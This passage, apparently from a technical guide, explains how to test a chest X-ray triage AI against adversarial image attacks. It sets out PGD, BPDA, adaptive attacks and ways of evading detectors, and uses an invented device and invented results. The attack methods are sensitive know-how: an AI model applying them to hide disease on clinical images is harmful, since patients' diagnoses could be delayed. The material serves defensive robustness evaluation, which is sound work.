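The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If adversarial training lowered sensitivity by only 0.2 points instead of 2, the trained model would do better once attackers altered about 1 image in 350. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and any benefit on blurred or noisy images. But with no recorded attacks on clinical models, there is little reason to think the rate for a hospital's own patients is close to 1 in 36.

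The evidence therefore supports compulsory disclosure more than a universal minimum score. Manufacturers would report the attack, its settings and the result for each important finding, and justify their own pass mark in the risk management file. A regulator could still set a minimum for a device type where someone has a clear motive to cheat and improving robustness reduces accuracy only slightly. The clearest motive so far is insurance fraud, but an insurer's software for checking claims is probably not a medical device, because it decides on payment rather than care. A minimum score in device law might therefore not cover the systems most likely to be attacked.

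## How is an attack test built into verification and validation?

A manufacturer can treat an attack test much like any other device test. The manufacturer starts from a possible harm to patients, writes a measurable requirement, and sets the pass mark before testing. Verification then checks the device against that requirement, and validation checks whether the chosen ε and the assumed attacker match what could happen in a clinic.

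This section's example is an invented device that checks frontal chest X-rays for pneumothorax. It receives each X-ray from the hospital's image archive, computes one logit, and flags the X-ray if the corresponding probability of pneumothorax is at least 0.2. Radiologists read flagged X-rays first. The test results below are also invented, but the device's design and its accuracy on unaltered X-rays resemble those of products on sale.

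### Hazard and threat model

If an attack hides a pneumothorax from this device, the X-ray stays in the ordinary queue and a radiologist reads it later. Real triage products work in a similar way. The FDA's summary for SmartChest, cleared in 2024, says that specialists should still read unflagged X-rays. The FDA's (2025) summary for Annalise Enterprise says that the software never lowers an X-ray's priority. The main hazard is therefore delay, which the FDA's cybersecurity guidance lists as one way attacks can harm patients. Delay is most dangerous in a tension pneumothorax, where the trapped air presses on the heart.

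False alarms can cause delay too. If an attacker makes the device flag 50 healthy patients, a radiologist who spends two minutes on each X-ray needs 100 minutes to read them. A patient with a pneumothorax could wait behind them, even though nobody altered that patient's image. The test therefore has to cover both false alarms and missed cases.

The threat model for this device is:

- **Goal:** hide a pneumothorax or cause a false alarm.
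- **Knowledge:** the full model, its threshold and every processing step.
- **Capability:** change any pixel of the stored X-ray by up to ε, but not the software or its settings.

A real intruder would probably know less than the attacker in a white-box test, who has full knowledge of the model. But Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy unless the owner can easily replace the secret and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Model weights don't meet the first condition, because replacing them means retraining the model. A white-box test is also the cautious choice, since a model that truly resists an attacker with full knowledge also resists one with less.

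### Choosing ε

A small pneumothorax may show only as a thin line at the edge of the lung. Suppose this line is 6 grey levels brighter than its surroundings on an 8-bit display in the faintest cases the device must detect. An L-infinity attack can darken the line and brighten its surroundings by ε each, which reduces the contrast by 2ε. If ε is 3 grey levels, the line disappears, and "no pneumothorax" becomes a fair reading of the altered image. If ε is 1 grey level, two-thirds of the contrast remains, so the manufacturer chooses ε = 1/255 on the displayed image.

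The same reasoning favours the L-infinity norm over L2 here. Changing every pixel of a 512 by 512 image by one level gives an L2 norm of 512 levels. Erasing a line 300 pixels long, 2 pixels wide and 6 levels bright gives an L2 norm of 147. An L2 budget that allowed the one-level change would also let an attacker erase that sign of disease.

The manufacturer has to measure the contrast in real cases that match the device's intended use. According to Innolitics' *ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax*, a digest of an FDA summary, that device is meant for pneumothoraces of 5 mm or larger. Contrast is only a rough guide, because a perturbation can obscure a line without erasing it. Radiologists should therefore diagnose altered and unaltered copies in random order before the manufacturer sets a perturbation budget. Curl and colleagues describe 2/255 as near-imperceptible and 32/255 as clearly visible,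 but even a change that is hard to see can make a faint pneumothorax harder to diagnose.

### A requirement that can fail

The finished requirement reads: "When an attacker changes each pixel of the X-ray by at most one displayed grey level, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for robust sensitivity must exceed 80% under the planned attacks." A second requirement sets the same threshold for robust specificity, the share of healthy patients the device still does not flag under attack.

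The 80% threshold comes from ordinary testing. Innolitics reports that the makers of EFAI PNXXR, another pneumothorax device, required the lower limits for sensitivity and specificity to exceed 0.8 on unaltered images. If the manufacturer uses the same threshold under attack, it must justify that choice in its risk management file.

Basing the pass mark on the lower limit accounts for the size of the test set. With 200 diseased patients, the device must still flag at least 172, or 86%, because 171 would put the lower limit just under 80%. If it detects 184 patients before the attack, the attacks may make it miss no more than 12 of them.

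The manufacturer can reuse the X-rays from its ordinary accuracy test, which already have expert labels. For SmartChest, the 300 pneumothorax test cases came from different hospitals than the training images. Two radiologists labelled each case independently, and a third settled disagreements. For robust sensitivity, the number of diseased patients matters more than the total number of cases. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* lists 619 test cases for the triage device BriefCase, of which only 139 had a pneumothorax.

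Developers must keep the test images out of training, including adversarial training. Testers may tune their attacks on these images, because a real attacker would also tune an attack to each image. The test set should include enough small pneumothoraces to report their results separately, as they are probably the easiest to hide.

### The model alone or the whole chain?

The invented device processes each X-ray in five steps:

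1. It maps a window of 2,048 stored levels onto 256 display levels and rounds the result.
2. It reduces noise and contrast differences between scanners, as ClearRead Xray Pneumothorax also does.
3. It shrinks the image from 3,072 by 3,072 pixels to 512 by 512.
4. The network computes a logit.
5. The software compares the logit with the threshold and sends a flag.

Attacking the network alone is quick and shows how fragile it is. But an intruder in the hospital's archive can change only the stored image, before any preprocessing. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also treats an attacker who can alter the input to preprocessing as more realistic. The requirement should therefore apply to the whole chain, from the stored image to the network's output. One displayed level equals 8 stored levels here, so the attack may change each stored pixel by up to 8 levels.

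Preprocessing can weaken an attack designed without it. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) reports that transfer attacks did less damage once the researchers restored each target model's usual preprocessing. Skipping these steps in a test could make the device look more fragile than it is, but it could look too robust if the test runs them and leaves them out of the gradient calculation.

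Resizing can also create a weakness that the network alone does not have. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes attacks that leave an image looking the same at full size but turn it into a different image when software shrinks it. In the invented device, each new pixel replaces 36 old ones. If the scaling function reads only 4 of those 36, an attacker can control the result by changing just those 4. Such an attack usually needs large changes to a few pixels, which a budget of one grey level excludes, so testing for this attack requires a separate test. OpenCV, Pillow and tf.image have their own scaling methods, so the test must use the same library and settings as the device.

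### Passing gradients through steps that have none

Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, solve this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real processing step when it computes the prediction, but uses a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. If the step, g, barely changes the image, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1:

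∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

Suppose PGD raises a pixel from 100 in steps of 0.2. The rounded value stays at 100 for two steps and becomes 101 at the third, when the pixel reaches 100.6. The attack has to store the unrounded value between steps, because rounding after every step would return the pixel to 100 each time.

Each part of the chain needs its own treatment:

| Step | Problem for the gradient | What the tester can do |
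|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Slope is zero almost everywhere | Use a slope of 1 on the backward pass |
| Window limits | Slope is zero outside the window | Use a slope of 1 for pixels that the budget could bring back inside |
| Noise reduction | May have no usable slope | Use the identity, or a smooth filter that behaves similarly |
| Resizing | The device's library may not supply gradients | Use a differentiable version on the backward pass |
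| Threshold | The flag is only on or off | Attack the logit |

Athalye and colleagues found that some attacks became far weaker or useless when the substitute was used for the prediction as well as the gradient. BPDA tends to need more iterations because each gradient is approximate. If a processing step is random, the tester averages the gradients over several random draws at each iteration.

After the attack, the tester rounds the altered X-ray's pixel values to whole numbers, saves the image in the hospital's file format and runs it through the finished device. Only the flag from that final run counts towards the result.

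### From cheap attacks to costly ones

Running fast attacks first can save work. If FGSM alone pushes robust sensitivity below the pass mark, the device has failed, because no later attack can raise the score. If sensitivity stays at or above the mark, the tester runs stronger attacks and scores each X-ray by its worst result across all attacks.

| Attack | Approximate effort per X-ray | What it adds |
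|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 gradient | Finds very fragile models quickly |
| PGD on the logit | 1,000 gradients (100 steps, 10 restarts) | Searches more thoroughly |
| AutoAttack, adapted for binary models | Over 1,000 gradients and up to 5,000 queries | Adjusts its step size and includes a search without gradients |
| Transfer attack | PGD on another model, plus the time to train it | Avoids the target's own gradients |
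| Query attack | Often 100,000 queries or more | Can work from the flag alone |
| Adaptive attack | Days or weeks of expert time for the whole test | Looks for weaknesses specific to this device |

Stopping after FGSM would leave most of the risk untested. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its main gradient test, and its hardened models had trained on FGSM examples. The test is one part of a broader security score, but its results are little evidence of how those models would withstand PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM alone, and against testing a model only with the attack used to train it.

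For the transfer attack, they suggest starting from a model that is as similar as possible to the target and trained on the same data. The manufacturer usually already has one, the version from before adversarial training. Attacking several models at once tends to produce perturbations that transfer better.

The Boundary Attack, a query attack introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), uses only the classifier's final decision. To hide a pneumothorax, it could start from a heavily altered X-ray that the device doesn't flag, then move it step by step towards the original while keeping it unflagged. This could take a long time on an installed device. SmartChest takes about 2.3 seconds per X-ray on a local server and 28.5 seconds on a cloud server, so 100,000 queries in sequence would take about 64 hours locally or 33 days in the cloud. Testers can avoid most of that wait by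 running the software in bulk on their own computers.

To build the adaptive attack, the tester first reads the design and asks why earlier attacks might have failed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes the usual next steps for the thirteen defences it examines: write a better loss, choose a way to optimise it, and revise both after each attempt. In the invented device, the likely reason is the noise reduction, which may remove the fine patterns that PGD tends to produce. The tester could therefore search for smoother patterns that pass through it.

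Open-source software covers most of this work. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) includes PGD and many other attacks, and newer projects still draw on it. HEART runs ART's attacks and reports which one worked best on each image, and *Auto-ART* (2026) names ART as a source of attack and defence components. Foolbox, Torchattacks and the original AutoAttack code are alternatives. *advertorch v0.1* (2019) documents a BPDA wrapper that takes the real step and its substitute as inputs. That release is old, so a tester should check that it works with current software or rewrite the wrapper, which takes only a few lines. For any of these tools, the manufacturer should check the date of the latest release and keep a copy of the version it used.

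### Working out the result

The manufacturer tests its first model on 200 patients with a pneumothorax and 300 without. It fails, so the developers retrain it with adversarial training and repeat the test:

| Result | First model, no attack | First model, attacked | Retrained model, no attack | Retrained model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged, of 200 | 184 | 31 | 183 | 174 |
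| Healthy patients left unflagged, of 300 | 282 | 66 | 279 | 262 |

The first model's robust sensitivity is 31/200, or 15.5% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 21%). Its attack success rate among detected cases is (184 − 31)/184, or 83%. The success rate leaves out the 16 patients whom the model missed before the attack, so a hospital needs the robust sensitivity to know how many patients the device would still flag under attack.

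The retrained model has a robust sensitivity of 87%, with an interval of about 82% to 91%, so it meets the requirement. Its robust specificity also passes, at 87.3% with a lower limit of 83%. On unaltered images, the model made one fewer detection and raised three more false alarms than before retraining, differences too small to distinguish from chance.

Missed disease and false alarms need separate figures because a manufacturer can easily reduce one by increasing the other. A device that flagged every X-ray would have a robust sensitivity of 100% but be useless for triage. Raising the threshold of Annalise Enterprise from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers its ordinary sensitivity for pneumothorax from 97.1% to 90.7% and raises its specificity from 88.2% to 96.7%.

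In the invented device, the same change would make a pneumothorax easier to hide and a false alarm harder to cause. If the attack runs to its full length instead of stopping at the first success, the tester can save the lowest logit it reached for each diseased patient and the highest for each healthy one. The tester can then get results for other thresholds without rerunning the attack, at least if it works directly on the logit.

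### What no failures in 300 cases would mean

Suppose an attack fails to change the answer for any of 300 randomly chosen patients. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

If an attack test finds no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of patients tested. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model, so zero failures would give an upper bound of about 0.3%.

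This bound accounts for chance in which patients were sampled. It assumes that future patients resemble those tested and that the attacker uses the same attack with the same settings. With 10,000 patients the bound would fall to 0.03%, but a stronger, untested attack could still make the device miss every pneumothorax.

### Does the test match the clinic?

The retrained model has passed verification. For validation, the FDA's cybersecurity guidance quotes ISO 13485's requirement that the product be able to meet the needs of its "specified application or intended use". The guidance also calls for evidence that security controls work in their environment of use.

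The manufacturer should first find out where an attacker could alter an X-ray. If the attacker can alter only the stored original, the change must also escape the radiologist's notice, so a perturbation budget of one grey level is plausible, though perhaps too small. If the attacker can alter the copy on its way to the device, nobody looks at that copy, so there is no reason to limit the change to one level. The attacker could also send another patient's healthy X-ray instead, which a hash check would catch but a more robust model would not.

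The manufacturer also has to check how hospitals use the flag. If an attack hides a pneumothorax, the delay may be tolerable where radiologists read the ordinary queue within an hour, but it may be much more serious where unflagged X-rays wait until the next morning. SmartChest's summary warns that an unflagged result does not rule out disease. If staff treat unflagged X-rays as clear, a hidden pneumothorax could go undiagnosed, and a pass mark based on a short delay would no longer be justified.

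The reader study is also part of validation. If radiologists change their diagnosis on many of the altered X-rays, ε is too large and the device may have failed the test by giving reasonable answers. If they diagnose every altered X-ray correctly, the manufacturer should consider testing a larger ε.

### Retesting after an update

Each new version of the model needs fresh attacks. Running the old altered X-rays through it would only be a transfer test, because the attacker computed those changes for the old weights. A new version might flag all 200 old images and still fail against PGD that uses its own gradients.

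Suppose an update raises the number of patients detected without an attack from 183 to 187 of the 200, but lowers the number detected under attack from 174 to 168. An accuracy test would show an improvement, but the update would miss the robustness requirement by four patients.

A new threshold, display window or scaling library can change the result even if the network stays the same, so these updates also need a retest. The manufacturer should repeat the test when researchers publish a much stronger attack, even if the device hasn't changed. If developers use the same X-rays to choose between many versions, they may gradually fit the model to the test set, so they should keep some patients' X-rays in reserve.

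### What the test report should contain

Blue Goat Cyber (2026), a security company, summarises the FDA's expectations for a penetration test report as the testers' independence, scope, duration, methods and results. An attack test needs the same information and some details specific to machine learning. For the invented device, the report should contain:

- the hazard, the threat model and the clinical reason for ε, with the reader study
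- the exact versions of the model, processing software, threshold and attack tools
- the norm, ε and pixel scale, in both stored and displayed grey levels
- where the test patients came from, who labelled their X-rays, and how many had small pneumothoraces
- every attack, with its loss, step size, steps, restarts and query limit
- any substitute used for a processing step on the backward pass
- the pass mark and the date on which the manufacturer fixed it
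- the number of patients flagged before and after the attacks, separately for diseased and healthy patients, with confidence intervals
- the worst result for each patient across all attacks, and results at larger budgets
- who ran the test, how long they spent, and how independent they were of the developers
- the changes that would require a retest

AppSec Labs, another security company, also reports attempts that failed. For an adaptive attack, this lets a reviewer see which weaknesses the testers looked for and suggest others. Carlini and colleagues recommend supplying a single command that runs the complete system on an input. With that command and the model file, an outside tester could repeat the attacks or try new ones without rebuilding the device.

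## Why is a passed attack test weak evidence of robustness?

A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, as long as the correct diagnosis has not changed. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because a different attack might succeed on the same image within the same budget. Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry. One working attack shows that someone can bypass a defence, but to prove the defence robust, its developer would have to show that no attack can succeed.

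The hypothetical pneumothorax device passed its test by flagging 174 of 200 diseased patients under attack, two more than it needed. If an outside tester found an attack that made it miss three more of these patients, the device would fail. The first version of the model flagged only 31, and further attacks couldn't reverse that failure because they could only lower the score.

### The score is an upper bound

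Let r(x) be 1 if the model classifies image x correctly after every change within the budget, and 0 otherwise. The true robust accuracy is the average of r over all test images. A test measures something else, s(x), which is 1 if the model classifies x correctly after the particular changes that the attack tried. An image that withstands every change also withstands those, so

r(x) ≤ s(x) for every image, and true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

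The difference between accuracy under the attack and true robust accuracy is the share of images for which an adversarial example exists but the attack missed it. The attack's results do not show how large that share is. The confidence interval around 174 out of 200 does not account for these misses either, because it reflects only random variation in which patients the manufacturer tested.

True robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation budget ε grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. If measured robust accuracy rises, the attack has failed to find some adversarial examples that exist within the larger budget.

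Calculating the exact value is rarely practical. Croce and colleagues point out that this is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them. An adapted AutoAttack tries several thousand of the allowed changes, a tiny fraction of the total.

Trying several thousand perturbed inputs can be enough to find a model's weak points if the gradients lead to them. Without that guidance, the search is close to random sampling, which is very poor at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem.

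### Gradient masking

A model masks its gradients when they don't help an attack to find adversarial examples that exist. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that results from how a developer designs a defence. It takes three forms:

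- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the software rounds its input or because the arithmetic is unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from models with random steps, where the slope measured in one run is a poor guide to the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a calculation passes through so many stages that the slopes shrink to almost nothing or become too large to use.

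A network can also learn to mask its gradients. Carlini and colleagues warn that weak adversarial training can make the gradient near each image point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. A very confident model can have the same effect on an attack that uses cross-entropy loss.

Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits that each developer had set. These are four of the results:

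| Defence | Why gradients failed | Accuracy under attack, developers | Accuracy under attack, Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | It turns each pixel into a string of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Some steps have no useful slope, and some are random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Each run gives a different gradient | 32.8% | 0% |
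| PixelDefend | A second network rebuilds the image in many stages | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the string the same, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues overcame this with BPDA, which replaced the jumps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient.

The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack lowered this to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The encoding had therefore weakened the network, although it looked much stronger in the developers' tests. In those tests, images computed on a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%, a sign that the developers' main attack was too weak, because an attack without access to the model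 should not do better than one with full access.

The input transformations included JPEG compression and reducing the number of grey levels. Both are ordinary steps in handling medical images, so a manufacturer could mask gradients without trying to build a defence.

Two of the nine defences, adversarial training by Mądry's group and a variation on it, did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the developers' claims about either.

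### Attacks designed for one defence

By 2020, nearly all developers of new defences tested them with adaptive attacks, which target a particular model or defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-examines thirteen defences from major conferences, almost all of which had already faced an adaptive attack. The researchers got past all thirteen with existing techniques, lowering accuracy substantially below the published figures. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

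One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss jumps up and down. The gradient measures the slope only between jumps, where the loss is nearly flat, so it can't be used to predict the next jump. The researchers instead estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image. Accuracy under attack fell from the 50.0% the developers had reported to 0.16%.

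Another defence was a detector that added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the logits shifted too much, on the theory that adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to noise. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The researchers who attacked the detector used PGD to make altered images produce the same logits as an ordinary image from another class. After they adjusted the attack to account for the noise as well, the detector caught none of the altered images, and the classifier got all of them wrong. The high detection rates that Ma and colleagues and Joel and colleagues reported for medical images are open to the same doubt, because none of their attacks targeted the detector.

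Yao, Bielik and colleagues partly automated adaptive attacks in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, although *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that nobody can automate them. Their software tries different attacks, settings and losses, and it removes layers that block gradients or applies BPDA to them. On 10 of the 24 CIFAR-10 models they tested, it lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did.

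The largest drops in measured robust accuracy required longer searches. For one model that can reject suspicious images, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 77.64%. A sequence of three attacks found by the software lowered this to 39.54%, and a sequence of eight lowered it to 26.87%. For a network by Xiao's group, the standard search gave 63.56%, close to AutoAttack's 64.91%. A longer time limit for each image lowered the result to 17.70%, but the attack took 38 hours instead of less than two. A tester who stopped after the standard search would have had two similar estimates, both more than 45 percentage points too high.

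Several groups have tested k-WTA networks with adversarial training at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tests by the developers | 50.0% to 52.4% |
| AutoAttack, as reported by Croce and colleagues | 18.50% |
| Square Attack with 30 restarts | 7.40% |
| Automated search by Yao and colleagues | 2.31% |
| Adaptive attack designed by hand | 0.16% |

The networks probably differed, since Yao and colleagues measured 5.40% with AutoAttack on theirs. They had also removed the type of attack already known to break this defence, to see whether the software could find another. It did, but the attack designed by hand was still stronger, and an automated search can only combine components that someone has already put into it.

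These models all classified ordinary photographs, and the researchers chose many of them for their unusual defences. The results show how wrong a standard test can be, but not how often it would be wrong for diagnostic devices.

### A weak search on chest X-rays

Even a good attack can miss adversarial examples if the tester gives it poor settings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy et al., 2022) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed studies from 2018 to 2021. Fourteen used potentially strong attacks, such as PGD, but ran them with very few steps and small budgets. Only two tested strong defences, and five others tested defences that were weak or already broken. Every study used a single collection of X-rays, and nine tested a single network design.

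The short attacks barely weaken the main finding about undefended models. If a few steps of PGD make a model misclassify every X-ray, more steps can't change the conclusion. Short attacks are a much bigger problem when a study reports that a model or defence resisted them.

Ghamizi and colleagues then ran their own tests on models that score 18 possible findings. They trained or obtained models based on different X-ray collections, drew 5,120 images from each test set, and attacked the models mainly with PGD. When they raised ε from 0.5/255 to 4/255, one measure of robust accuracy rose from 3.84% to 8.06%.

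That figure must overstate the true robust accuracy, because an attacker with a budget of 4/255 could reuse the changes found at 0.5/255, all of which are still allowed. The true accuracy at 4/255 is therefore at most 3.84%, no more than half the measured figure. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space.

The choice of loss may also have contributed. If PGD was raising the total error over all 18 findings, it could have done so without changing which finding ranked first, and this measure depends only on the top-ranked finding.

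### When the measure changes the ranking

The measure that rose was top-1 accuracy, which checks whether the finding with the highest score matches the label. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that this is too strict for chest X-rays, because patients often have several diseases and radiologists disagree about which is most likely. They therefore define a top-k accuracy for each image:

top-k accuracy = (number of findings in both the true top k and the predicted top k) / k

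If the true top three findings for an image are a mass, fluid and a collapsed area of lung, and the model's top three are a mass, fluid and pneumothorax, its top-3 accuracy for that image is two-thirds. Top-3 robust accuracy fell from 34.56% to 13% as ε rose from 0.5/255 to 4/255, so it at least changed in the expected direction.

When a patient has only one finding, the other two places in the true top three go to diseases the patient doesn't have, and the measure's definition doesn't specify which ones.

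Ghamizi and colleagues give no top-k accuracy for unaltered images, so it is also unclear how much the attacks reduced accuracy. One network, trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had a top-1 accuracy between 15.66% and 15.81% under attacks computed on five other networks. These similar results suggest that the attacks hardly affected the network and that its accuracy was already low without them.

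For three of the six networks, every transferred attack lowered top-1 accuracy further than the white-box attack did. The network trained on a mixture of collections kept 4.78% accuracy under the white-box attack, but only 2.25% to 2.53% under the transferred ones. A white-box attacker could have used the same images, so the white-box attack clearly missed the most damaging images available. The attacks were therefore too weak to support Ghamizi and colleagues' conclusion that some chest X-ray models resist attacks and that earlier reports of 100% success are far from true.

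They also propose a risk measure, based on how often findings occur together in the NIH collection. Infiltration and atelectasis often appear on the same X-ray, but infiltration and pneumothorax rarely do. If a model first reports infiltration, a change that makes it report pneumothorax therefore adds more risk than one that makes it report atelectasis. The measure multiplies the model's output for each finding by a weight for how rarely that finding accompanies the original one, then adds up the results:

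risk = Σ_i C_i · f_i(x̂)

Here f_i(x̂) is the model's output for finding i on the altered image, and C_i is the rarity weight.

A targeted version of PGD that pushed models towards these unlikely combinations was much more effective than the first attack, lowering the NIH network's top-1 accuracy from 13.78% to 2.69%. If both attacks had the same budget, the first one missed many errors that were possible within it.

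The most robust network depends on the measure. These are the results of the risk attack with a cross-entropy loss on NIH images:

| X-rays used for training | Top-1 accuracy | Top-3 accuracy | Squared error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 2.69% | 12.43% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| CheXpert | 1.19% | 8.19% | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| PadChest | 0.19% | 16.5% | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| MIMIC | 0.69% | 1.75% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
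| RSNA | 0% | 0% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Mixture | 3.00% | 11.12% | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The mixture has the best top-1 accuracy, PadChest the best top-3 accuracy, NIH the lowest risk and RSNA the lowest squared error. The RSNA network's top-ranked finding is never right, but squared error doesn't reflect this because it measures how far the outputs move rather than whether they lead to the right diagnosis.

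The risk measure improves on treating all errors alike, but rarity is a poor proxy for harm. An attack that hides a pneumothorax without producing an unusual finding in its place adds little to the score. The measure also starts from the model's top-ranked finding, which may be wrong even before the attack. For a device that triages patients, robust sensitivity for each important finding is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

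### Warning signs

Carlini and colleagues list results that should make a tester suspect the attack instead of trusting the model:

| Warning sign | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|
| FGSM breaks more images than PGD | Many steps can achieve anything that one step can, so PGD is probably stuck or badly set up |
| A larger budget breaks no more images | The larger budget includes every smaller change |
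| A huge budget leaves accuracy above guessing | The attacker has enough room to erase the whole image |
| An attack without gradients beats one with them | It has less information, so the gradients are probably misleading |
| A transfer attack beats a white-box attack | A white-box attacker knows more and could use the same images |
| Random changes succeed where the attack fails | Random search uses no knowledge of the model |
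| Doubling the number of steps breaks more images | The first run had not finished |
| The attack still fails when the tester fixes a model's random choices | The randomness can no longer explain the failure |
| The attack still fails when the tester removes the defence | An ordinary network should be easy to break, so something else is blocking the attack |

Pal and colleagues' chest X-ray tests and the kidney-slide tests at ε = 0.1 both showed this kind of sign, because FGSM sometimes did more damage than a many-step attack.

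The test with a huge budget is especially useful because the right answer is known in advance. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every X-ray into the same plain grey square. If the pneumothorax device flags that square, the attacker can cause a false alarm for every healthy patient, and if it doesn't, the attacker can hide every pneumothorax. Either robust sensitivity or robust specificity must therefore be zero. If an attack at this budget leaves both at 60%, the attack is faulty.

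Testers should also compare attacks image by image, because overall success rates can hide a problem. Suppose PGD and Square Attack each make the classifier misread 40 of 200 X-rays. If they succeed on the same 40, the comparison shows no sign of a problem. But if Square Attack succeeds on 25 that PGD missed, the testers should find out why the gradients failed on those images.

A useful control is to run the same attack on a model that should fail. The first version of the pneumothorax model serves this purpose, since the attack made it miss most cases. This shows that the attack software works on an ordinary network, but adversarial training could still have changed the second network in a way that stops the software from working.

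Passing all these checks is reassuring but not conclusive. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest defences don't.

### Changes outside the norm limit

A test with a strong attack can also cover the wrong changes. Rotating a 512-pixel-wide X-ray by one degree moves points at its sides by about 4.5 pixels. Where a bright rib borders a dark lung, this could change a single pixel by dozens of grey levels. Raising the contrast by 10% can raise a pixel from level 150 to 165. Neither change alters the diagnosis, but both are far outside a budget of one grey level, so a pass at that budget gives no direct evidence about them, or about the generated chest X-rays that Pal and colleagues used.

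Carlini and colleagues recommend testing rotations and shifts when a developer claims that a model is robust in general. Rotations from −10 to 10 degrees in steps of one degree, combined with shifts of up to 5 pixels in each direction, give 21 × 11 × 11 = 2,541 versions of each X-ray. A tester can run all of them without gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect the result. If the device gets every version right, it has no failures on that grid, but it could still fail at a rotation between these steps, such as 3.5 degrees.

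They also suggest testing with noise and common faults such as blur. Developers should not train on the same changes, because the model might then learn to handle only those. The tester must also decide whether to report average accuracy over the changes, as benchmarks for blurred and noisy images usually do, or the worst result for each patient. A device might classify 95% of the rotated versions of an X-ray correctly and still misclassify more than a hundred, any of which a dishonest clinic could submit.

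Passing an attack test within a norm limit may be some indirect evidence of robustness to other image changes. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on corrupted photographs and on photographs from other sources. However, when Mouton and colleagues degraded medical images, adversarial training helped on tissue slides and retinal scans but not on chest X-rays, so a manufacturer would have to test these changes directly.

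In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), Lorenz and colleagues argue that the benchmark's usual budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors recognise nearly all the altered images. They also argue that results on tiny photographs do not carry over well to larger ones. The second point applies strongly to medical scans. The first is less convincing, because an attacker who knows about a detector can often design an attack that evades it.

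### The case for standard attacks

PGD and AutoAttack are still useful because they take little effort compared with having an expert design an adaptive attack. In Yao and colleagues' tests on a single graphics card, AutoAttack took between 4 minutes and about 14 hours per model. Another laboratory can also repeat the test with the same settings, whereas the result of an adaptive attack depends on the skill of the person who designs it.

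Failing a standard attack is also conclusive evidence that a model is not robust. The accuracy of undefended chest X-ray models falls to almost zero when PGD changes pixels by about one grey level, and interpreting that result takes no expertise. Carlini and colleagues add that a model that fails within a small norm limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, but passing within that limit does not show that it will withstand them.

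Standard tests have often been accurate for adversarially trained models. Yao and colleagues tested five leading networks whose developers had improved adversarial training instead of adding a new kind of defence. Their automated search reduced robust accuracy to at most 0.08 percentage points below AutoAttack's result. Croce and colleagues report that the two best attacks on the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, which many researchers have attacked, differed by only 0.03 points. AutoAttack made large errors mainly on models with random steps, detectors or layers that block gradients.

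This suggests that a manufacturer should prefer a simple, well-studied defence. If it uses plain adversarial training and finds none of the warning signs, the model's AutoAttack score is probably close to its score under a better attack. If it adds a detector, random noise or an unusual layer, the same score is weak evidence until skilled testers have attacked that addition. The comparison with CIFAR-10 is only a guide, since nobody has attacked a diagnostic model as thoroughly as the network from Mądry's group.

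### What a pass supports

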